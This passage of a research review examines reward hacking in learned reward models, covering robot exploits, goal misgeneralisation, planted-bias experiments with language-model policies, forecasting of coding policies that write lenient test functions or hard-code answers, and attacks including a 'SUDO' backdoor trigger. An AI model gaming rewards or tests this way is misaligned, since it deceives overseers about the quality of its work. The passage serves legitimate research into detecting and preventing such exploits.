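The last two rows rule out a failure of reinforcement learning. If the problem had been that the algorithm did not find good behaviour, the learned reward would have scored the successful policy higher than the failed one. It scored the failed policy higher in all three tasks, so the algorithm had followed the learned reward.

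A fourth task, in which a simulated cheetah runs forward, shows the opposite pattern. With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned one. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the second policy's poor performance to reinforcement learning. But with only 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

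Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which the problem occurs, so these results don't indicate how common it is.

### When the reward is right and the policy learns the wrong goal

The same check can distinguish a bad reward model from goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on the correct reward competently pursues something else in a new setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The reward function gives this behaviour no points, whereas the learned rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments gave the bad behaviour more points than the good.

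Making the reward model causal cannot fix goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is already correct. More varied training can fix it, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

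An agent can also learn the wrong goal by pursuing something that helps cause the reward. In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the agent was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

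### Sorting the exploits

Tien and colleagues label every input feature as causal if it enters the true reward and as a "distractor" if it does not. These labels make it possible to sort their three exploits.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching. The learned reward was slightly higher at high angular velocity, which is not part of the true reward, so the main exploited feature is spurious. The reward model also had the wrong signs for two causal features, rewarding a larger vertical offset from the target and more torque at one joint.

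A slight preference for spinning was enough to outweigh the reward for closing the distance because the arm could spin so fast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reward model gives 1 point for each unit of distance closed and 0.01 points for each unit of angular velocity. Closing a gap of 0.4 units then earns 0.4 points, while spinning at an angular velocity of 100 earns 1 point.

The feeding robot's exploit, described earlier, relied on a causal feature whose relation to the reward was learned incorrectly. The learned reward rose at a nearly constant rate towards the back of the head, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once past the mouth.

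The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Its reward model gave too much weight to the commands for two joints and used a signed difference instead of a distance. Tien and colleagues describe the weight on the joint commands as spurious, but they list the robot's actions among the causal features because the true reward penalises large actions. So by their own labels, this exploit also relied on causal features whose relation to the reward the model had learned incorrectly.

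A developer who had these labels and distrusted only the distractors would have caught the main cause of the spinning arm but missed the other two exploits. Likewise, removing distractors improved performance in Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed, but did not help in feeding, because the main error there involved the spoon's position.

In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, added data, enlarged the network, and made every cause observable and every label correct, but the policy still failed. A proper scratch requires contact with the target, movement since the last contact, and limited force. Performance improved greatly when they added one feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. The reward model had therefore failed to learn how the three conditions combine, and removing spurious features does not address that problem.

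They created a fourth exploit by hiding a causal feature, the food, from the reward model. The robot then brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth and spilled what was on it. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main feeding experiment, so results on this task vary considerably with the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model much more than it limited the robot.

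### Noise, larger networks and corrections during training

Tien and colleagues also tested four kinds of labelling error: choosing at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, giving less weight to early events, skipping pairs in which both recordings were bad, and flipping 10% of the labels. Test accuracy with random choices or skipped pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. The random choices mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs.

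To see why, they measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, using a metric that is zero for equivalent rewards. They measured it on the states in the preference data and again on the states the policy visited during reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Distance on preference data | Distance on the policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Randomly mistaken labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
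| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The mistaken labels and the larger network each produced a reward that matched the true one better on the preference data but worse on the states the policy visited. Anyone auditing the reward models only on the preference data would have picked the worse one both times. With enough data, though, feeding performance rose steadily with network size.

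Two attempts to correct the reward during training failed. The first penalised the policy for leaving the range of the preference data, as estimated by a separate network. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network too. The second collected ten new recordings from the current policy in each of 50 rounds, labelled them with the true reward and updated the reward model. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Bechavod and colleagues proved that repeated refitting eventually finds the true weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the rewards in these experiments did not have that form.

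### How often a misleading feature leads to failure

The grid worlds of Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on whether a spurious feature in the data always leads to failure. Their six tasks contain three kinds of misleading cue: an extra observation (such as the glass of water described earlier), the usual position of the goal, and the usual colour of the object to fetch. The position and colour cues are right in 90% of training environments but unreliable in the test. At most 10% of the recordings have low returns, to imitate real settings where failures are hard to collect.

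The new method inserts each selected recording into a ranking. Finding a recording's place among 30 others takes about five comparisons, which determine its order relative to all 30. In a test with 25 runs per method, the new method failed twice and standard preference learning failed six times, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). In a separate test on the lava task, standard preference learning needed ten times as many preference pairs to become as consistent as the new method.

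The standard method succeeded in 19 runs, although their data had the same kind of misleading correlation as the data in the six failures. In the successful runs, either the reward model didn't learn the spurious cue, or it did and the policy still achieved an acceptable return. Chen and colleagues think that whether the reward model learns the cue determines the outcome. If so, knowing the correlations in the data is not enough to predict what a particular reward model will favour.

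Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask raters for a reason as well as a choice. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the choice cannot reveal whether size or colour matters, but "it picks up the large box" can. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the method splits the representation $\phi$ of a recording into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

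$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder towards giving both recordings the same reward. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when correlations change, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks.

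The reason does not guarantee a causal representation, because the network that produces $\phi$ is itself learned and could represent redness along the direction for "large" if the two always occurred together. Ruling this out still requires comparisons in which one occurs without the other. The policies also learned from existing recordings, so they had less opportunity to discover extreme behaviour such as the spinning arm.

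### What was visible before the robots misbehaved

Tien and colleagues traced the exploits by computing saliency maps along the trained policy's behaviour. These maps show how much the learned reward would change if each input changed slightly at each moment. For Reacher, this showed that the learned reward increased slightly with angular velocity and that the policy had reached a very wide range of velocities.

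Some clues to the exploit were available before a policy was trained. The recordings contained slightly more fast-moving states with high reward than one would expect, and few states with the spoon behind the head. Someone could also have computed the reward model's slopes on the recordings. But the reward model had 13 input values for Reacher, 40 for feeding and 42 for scratching, and many of them will correlate slightly with reward by chance. The velocity correlation was slight and mattered only because the arm could move much faster than it had in the recordings. Predicting the exploit would have required estimating which states the policy could reach, as well as listing the features the reward model favoured. Tien and colleagues did not attempt such a prediction.

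The labels in these experiments came from the true reward, apart from deliberately added errors. The experiments therefore include nothing like flattery, which affects the label but not the true reward. Sorting the exploits also depended on having a short formula for the true reward, which chatbot developers lack.

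## Attempts to predict exploitation before training starts

Tien and colleagues identified their robots' exploits after training. An experimenter can instead plant a flaw by adding a known preference to an otherwise ordinary reward, then train a policy on it and check whether any early measurement would have predicted the result. If causal status determines what agents exploit, planted features with the same status should lead to the same outcome.

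### One bonus, eight training runs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test of this kind called CHERRL. The reward comes from a language model that acts as a judge. It reads a response alongside a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain, and gives a score from 0 to 1. The judge does the job of a reward model, although the researchers did not fit it to comparisons. To its score they add a bonus from a second judge, which checks only whether the response has one chosen feature:

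$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

In the main runs $\alpha = 0.5$, so showing the feature adds half the full range of the clean score to the reward. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track both parts and treat the clean score as the true reward. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

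Each of the eight runs trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a bonus for one of four planted features: particular words, a friendly tone, the response's praise of itself, or a rigid three-part format. The tasks came from two sets, VerInstruct for following detailed instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The features are spurious by construction, because adding one earns the bonus without improving the answer.

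Wang and colleagues place the onset of hacking at the first step where the average gap between the biased and clean scores exceeds a threshold and the feature appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
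|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not given | None | Not given |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Format | Not given | None | Not given |

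The policy hacked the reward in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Causal status and the bonus were the same in every run, so neither can explain these differences. The kind of feature doesn't explain them either. The policy exploited a friendly tone sooner than any other feature on HealthBench but never on VerInstruct, and it exploited the three-part format on VerInstruct but not on HealthBench.

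A developer who flagged all eight spurious features that the judge rewarded would have raised two false alarms. That rate applies to a very large bonus and runs of this length. Wang and colleagues think the policy might have found those two features with much more training.

Neither condition for onset requires quality to fall, so onset alone shows only amplification. The last column of the table is better evidence of harm. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench, the medical one. Training on the clean reward raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4, and every hacked run ended below the clean run on the same task. The words and tone runs on HealthBench still finished slightly above the starting policy, so the planted bonus reduced their improvement but didn't make them worse than before training.

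Self-praise had the latest onset and the lowest final score on both tasks. These are single runs, but they suggest that the feature a policy exploits first need not be the one that lowers the final score most. The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with a language model as evaluator, the VerInstruct self-praise run scored 10.5 and the clean run 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favours some of the same features the policy had learned to produce.

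### What the first sixty steps revealed

To explain the onsets, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps, before hacking had begun in any run. They called a response successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses. With $B$ for "has the feature" and $T$ for "is successful", the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1 - P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1 - P(B \mid \neg T)\big)}.$$

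The odds ratio equals 1 when a feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. A feature found in 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones has an odds ratio of 0.54, about the same as for self-praise.

Features with lower odds ratios tended to take over later. This held without exception within each task, and the rank correlation across all six hacked runs is −0.83. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with success when the two often occur together. This fits the earlier result that a feature rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward.

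The odds ratio does not account for how common the feature is. If a share $p$ of responses has the feature, the bonus contributes $\alpha\,p(1-p)$ to the covariance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 0.105 for a feature in 30% of responses and 0.005 for one in 1%. A feature that the policy never produces contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the feature was rare. They give no odds ratios for those runs, so it is unknown whether the measure could have distinguished them from the other six.

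Their figures also contradict their conclusion that features with lower odds ratios always took longer to discover, which they drew after repeating two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet its onset came later, at step 316 instead of 133. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. When they computed the odds ratios from only the first 30 steps, format had the higher value and the later onset at all three bonus sizes. The measure may work better within a task than between tasks, but the evidence for this is only three hacked runs per task.

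Those six runs also contain fewer than six distinct features. On HealthBench, the planted words were a closing phrase like "feel free", and the planted tone appeared as polite or reassuring closings. These two features are so similar that it is not surprising they appeared within 25 steps of each other.

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon a policy finds a feature and "exploitability" for how fast the feature spreads afterwards. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct. To test whether the format was hard for the policy to write, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster.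 It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at all three bonus sizes, whereas the planted words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30.

A developer could run this request test before training, since it needs only the starting policy. However, the evidence for it comes from one slow run, and a policy that can produce a feature on request may still never learn that the feature increases reward. Qwen3-4B could almost always write in a friendly tone when asked, but it never started doing so consistently on VerInstruct.

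### Forecasting when a known exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts, before a training run begins, the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses will hack the reward. It uses coding tasks with known loopholes left open, and the reward comes from running tests, not from a learned reward model. In one set of tasks, the prompt mentions a function called `run_tests()` without showing it, so the policy can write its own lenient version. In the other, the policy can earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

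Deng and colleagues found that the obvious predictor, how often the starting policy already hacks, isn't enough. One policy hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach the halfway point. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when they changed the order of the prompts, the number of responses sampled per prompt, or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The timing varied even between runs with identical settings.

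Their simulator replaces the language model with a table. For each prompt, the table holds the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else. A simulated training step draws responses from these probabilities and then updates the whole table:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the table, $B_t$ is the batch of simulated responses, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviours, and the term $\beta$ introduces new ones, including hacks that spread from one prompt to others. The simulator learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a few real training runs. To forecast a new run, Deng and colleagues sample responses from its starting policy to fill in the first table and then simulate the planned run many times.

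The training algorithm they imitate scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If $k$ of $n$ responses earn the full reward and the rest all earn the same lower amount, each of the $k$ gets a relative reward of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. A hack gets 3.9 if it is the only success among 16 responses, but 1 if half of them succeed. Training therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on prompts that the policy can't yet solve honestly.

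Putting easy prompts first brought on hacking earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard prompts then come together late in training, with few correct answers to compete with the hacks. Sampling more responses per prompt also sped up hacking. A hack with a probability of 0.1% per response appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses, but 6.2% of groups of 64.

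For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, used it to forecast eight different set-ups of the larger Qwen3-4B, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each set-up. The median forecast was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict the other five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. One set-up had an error of exactly zero under both methods, presumably because hacking never reached half of the responses and every run counted as ending at the last step. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

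Deng and colleagues then used simulations alone to pick four prompt orders that they predicted would delay hacking, and trained real policies with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Few studies in this literature make a forecast, act on it and check the result.

However, the forecast covers only when hacking will dominate, not which hack it will be. The simulator needs a detector for each known loophole and example runs on the same set of prompts, so it could not have predicted the goblin problem at OpenAI.

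The hard-coding tasks do contain a small choice between exploits, because a response that passes only the visible examples can be either an honest but faulty solution or one that hard-codes the answers. Faulty solutions were relatively common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. A developer who ranked failures by frequency would have predicted the wrong exploit. The simulator did better when Deng and colleagues used it to identify the prompts most likely to spread hacking to others. The top three all had shortcut or hard-coded answers, including one that returned memorised values for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. However, the simulator had learned this from runs in which the hacking had already happened.

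### Explanations tested by editing responses

Unless researchers planted the flaw in a reward model themselves, they have to identify it before they can predict whether a policy will exploit it. Shapira and colleagues showed that reward scores can forecast whether best-of-n will raise or lower agreement with the user, but they chose agreement as the feature to test. An audit tries to derive the list of features from the reward model. Researchers could then test that list as a forecast by training a policy and counting the hits, misses and false alarms.

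In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a reward model's preferences. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses that the reward model scored differently, and proposes specific behaviours that might account for the gap, such as restating the user's situation before answering. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. He and colleagues train the explainer further to prefer proposals that pass both tests over those that fail either.

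The reward model scores the edits, not a human rater, so the test shows what causes the learned reward. The test takes little enough compute that it can be run thousands of times, but it gives no information about the true reward.

He and colleagues tried the trained explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the proposed behaviours passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Clumsy edits may account for some of the failures.

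From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, they drew up a list of six suspected weaknesses:

- padding an answer with words that add little;
- polished or technical wording that makes the same content seem more expert;
- repeating details that the user supplied;
- adding neighbouring topics that nobody asked about;
- more assertive phrasing;
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

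To identify weaknesses from the preferences, they excluded behaviours that seemed related to real quality, using a language model to help filter the candidates. The whole proposal depends on this causal sorting, which relies on judgement, whereas the earlier step relied on a test. The judgement can depend on the particular answer, since a stated range of uncertainty improves an answer if the range is right.

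Some of the preferences also conflict. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B rewards both padding and plain, upfront answers with little commentary. Each preference may well hold for some pairs of responses, but a policy can't fully satisfy both in the same answer. A developer therefore can't predict from these preferences alone whether training will make answers longer or shorter.

In their main experiments, they use the six listed weaknesses to build extra training examples for the reward model, then test it on benchmarks of fixed responses. Accuracy on one benchmark of hacked responses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after the same amount of ordinary preference data. The list evidently describes something real about the reward model, but these experiments do not compare it with what a policy exploits, so there is no hit or miss rate for exploits. He and colleagues also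 mention a method by Atticus Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, in which language models repeatedly propose and test possible biases. They describe its aim as identifying biases.

### Attacks and sparse features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with attacks that try to reverse a reward model's correct ranking of two responses without changing their meaning. One attack calculates which words affect the score most, has GPT-4o rephrase the text at those points, and repeats this until the ranking flips. Another appends a warning to the better answer and a reassurance, such as "This response is helpful and safe for users", to the worse one. The third uses a reward model that was trained on poisoned data and reverses its ranking whenever the prompt contains "SUDO".

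The researchers then look inside the reward model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that translates the reward model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text, and learns to reconstruct the original activity from the list. The hope is that each number will track one recognisable property. For the $j$-th number, let $d_j$ be the absolute difference between its values for the two responses in a pair. The feature is unstable if an attack shifts this difference by more than some threshold $E$ on average:

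$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_j(\text{original pair}) - d_j(\text{attacked pair})\big]\,\big| > E.$$

The idea resembles invariance, with the original and attacked texts as two environments. But invariance requires a stable relation between a feature and the target, whereas this test only checks whether the feature's values change, which can happen without misleading anyone.

On a safety dataset, a classifier using the sparse features distinguished paraphrased pairs from original ones with 92% to 95% accuracy. A classifier using the reward model's raw activations reached only 51% to 56%, little better than guessing. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 79% to 96% with the sparse features and 68% to 82% with the raw activations.

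Recognising an attack is easier than finding what made it work. To partly test whether the method finds the cause, the researchers suppressed the sparse features that each attack had raised most and checked whether the correct ranking returned. It returned in about 95% of pairs for the "SUDO" attack, but in only 14% to 49% for paraphrases, depending on the reward model and the dataset. Suppression is imprecise, so it may itself account for some of the failures. Still, the method seems to locate the cause well when it is a single word and much less well when many small changes combine.

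The main experiments do not compare the unstable features with a policy's exploits, and the paper leaves monitoring those features during reinforcement learning to future work. The features may not match the exploits, because an attacker can try any wording that moves the score, whereas a policy learns only from responses it happens to produce. For example, an attacker can append the reassurance in one line, but Wang and colleagues' policy took more than 450 steps to adopt the very similar self-praise they had planted.

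A developer could make the search more realistic by training a separate policy to attack the reward model and recording the exploits it finds. Those exploits would be real, but finding them would require much the same training run that they were supposed to predict. Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that a different prompt order or more responses could change how quickly hacking spreads.

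### A ranked list and a trained policy

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a list with a policy's behaviour. It starts with named attributes, including length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, and trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, with one feature tied to each attribute. The network learns what to track from natural differences between responses, and learns the direction from rewrites that change one attribute at a time. The average correlation between the features and their attributes rose from 0.26, for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, to 0.55, which still leaves much of each attribute unaccounted for.

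For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by two quantities. One is the size of the covariance between the reward and the attribute's feature $z_a$:

$$G_a = \big|\,\text{Cov}(r, z_a)\,\big|.$$

The other measure is how much the scores change on average when an edit reduces the reward model's dependence on the attribute. The method adds each attribute's two ranks, then edits the reward model to depend less on the attributes that rank highest overall.

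$G_a$ looks like the covariance that governs amplification, but the absolute value discards the sign, so a high rank for hedging could mean that a policy will hedge more or less. The method also computes the covariance on the dataset's responses, which may be quite different from the policy's. Neither limitation matters much for repairing a reward model, which is what Liu and colleagues built the ranking for. On one benchmark, the chosen edits included the most helpful one in 86% of cases. That figure measures how well the ranking finds edits that improve benchmark accuracy, not how often it predicts an exploit.

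They also trained two policies with the original RM-Mistral-7B and with an edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
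| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward model raised length, verbosity and sycophancy in both policies. In Qwen3-4B, quality hardly changed, and the edited reward model led to better answers with 46 fewer words. This looks like exploitation, but the edit can change several attributes at once, so the table doesn't show which one was responsible. In Llama-3.2-3B, quality improved by about the same amount with either reward model, so the extra words and agreement were wasteful but apparently not harmful.

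Three attributes on the list therefore did increase. The main results don't show whether confidence, hedging, formatting or emoji also increased, and Liu and colleagues don't compare an attribute's rank with how much it rose, so the audit's rates of misses and false alarms are unknown. Most developers would also have guessed that answers would become longer, wordier and more sycophantic, and an audit is useful only if it predicts exploitation better than developers can without it.

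Because He and colleagues audited a reward model of the same name, their list allows a second, unplanned comparison. Padding was one of their six suspected weaknesses, and verbosity rose. The table has no measurement for the other five. They also found a preference for friendly, validating language, which they connect with sycophancy, and sycophancy also rose.

Any such comparison also needs a rule for deciding when a name on a list matches an exploit. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they had AI agents read the logs of their six hacked runs and report when the hacking started and what form it took. The agents could not see the clean scores or which feature had been planted. The most accurate agent dated the start of hacking with an average error of 20 steps, but its descriptions were less exact. It labelled the "feel free" closings as inflated length, although it cited the phrase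 as evidence, and labelled the friendly tone as padding with commentary. A version built on another language model labelled self-praise on HealthBench as a formatting template. Under a strict rule, several of these labels are misses, but a loose rule would count "too long" as a match for almost any exploit that adds a sentence. The agents also had complete records of the exploitation, which are not available to an audit before training.

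## Reward models trained to ignore spurious features

A developer can try to train a reward model to respond only to the causes of quality, rather than audit a finished one. This indirectly tests whether causal features are the safe ones. If they are, a policy optimised against such a model should exploit it less.

A convincing test would need a measure of the true reward that doesn't depend on the reward model. It would also need to keep raising the optimisation pressure, because a policy may find an exploit only after moving far from its starting point. The test should include spurious features that nobody had listed, because a reward model trained to ignore length may well stop favouring long answers but could still favour another spurious feature.

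Somebody or something also has to sort the features, and the designs differ most in how they do this.

### Researchers name the spurious features

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, choose a spurious variable $Z$, such as length, and train the reward model to ignore it. (They are a different team from the one that built CHERRL.) Their goal is counterfactual invariance:

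$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$. Nobody can observe what a response of 100 words would have been at 50 words, so they enforce a weaker condition. In their assumed causal graph, the part of a response that $Z$ does not affect is also statistically independent of $Z$. A counterfactually invariant score must then have the same distribution at every value of $Z$.

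They sort the responses into bins by $Z$ and add a penalty for differences between the bins:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a flexible family. It is zero when the distributions match. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

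Ye and colleagues treat several features at once with a method called PRISM. They regard lengthening a response or making it more flattering as a transformation $g$ that should not affect the score. In theory, they compare responses with an invariant kernel, a measure of similarity $\kappa$ averaged over all pairs of transformations:

$$\mathcal{K}(y_w, y_l \mid x) = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g y_w, g' y_l \mid x)\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g').$$

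They cannot compute this integral, so in practice they measure each named shortcut $j$ with a number $\Phi_j$. Length is a character count, and vocabulary is the share of distinct words. GPT-4o rates other features from 0 to 10. The training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. $K$ is close to 1 when the two have similar shortcut measurements and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it makes the model learn more from pairs in which the shortcuts cannot explain the choice. This effect is small, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. At a score gap of 1, it strengthens a pair's influence by at most about 7%. The second term penalises any correlation between the scores and a shortcut.

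The features GPT-4o rates include sycophancy, but also creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is surely a cause of quality, so part of this loss discourages the reward model from scoring helpful answers higher.

Both methods penalise statistical dependence, which can exist without any causal effect. In the earlier example, quality $q$ and a confident tone $s$ agree in 80% of responses, and only $q$ matters. The ideal causal reward is $q$ alone, but it correlates with tone, so both methods penalise it. Among rewards of the form $q + ws$, the only one uncorrelated with tone is $q - 0.6s$, which deducts points for a harmless feature. By the covariance formula, quality then improves 36% more slowly at first than under $q$ alone, but confident responses do not initially become more common. These penalties can therefore stop a feature from spreading without making the reward model causal. The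 conditional version avoids the problem if every chosen response is good and every rejected one is bad, because $q$ is then constant within each group.

Ye and colleagues trained PRISM from Llama-3 8B on about 800,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks fixed pairs correctly, it averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and 87.0% for the best earlier method. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in style, a version based on Llama-3.1 8B scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. Its scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it was right on only 46.9% of the benchmark's hardest pairs, which is worse than guessing, so some feature of the worse responses was still raising their scores.

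In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start from an edit that, by assumption, changes only spurious features. They label the original and edited responses as equally good and ask which of these ties are most useful for training. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward. For two tied responses, let $m$ be the difference in this reward and $d$ the difference in spurious features. In a simplified model, the tie's gradient with respect to the spurious weights is

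$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

A tie with $m = 0$ has no effect, so they select the ties with the largest gaps.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks, choosing between hotels and preferring safe responses. Irrelevant hotel details and added emojis predicted the right choice in training but the wrong one in the test. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on the hotel task and 68.4% on the safety task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. This is an efficient way to remove a flaw, but only if someone already knows the flaw and has an edit that isolates it.

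### A language model names the causal features

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces CROME, which lists the causes of quality and leaves the spurious features unnamed. It builds its training data in four steps:

1. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
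3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and add them to the original comparisons.

For example, a long and a short explanation of why the sky is blue are equally useless as replies to a question about boiling eggs. If the reward model scores the long one higher there, the tie label corrects it. With $\Delta$ for the score gap in a pair, the two-part loss is

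$$-\sum_{\text{original, edited}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big].$$

The first part teaches the model to prefer the better answer. The second is smallest when two tied answers have equal scores. It is 0.69 per pair at a gap of zero and 1.13 at a gap of 2, with $\lambda = 1$ as in the experiments. (The paper prints the second part with the opposite sign, which would push the scores apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

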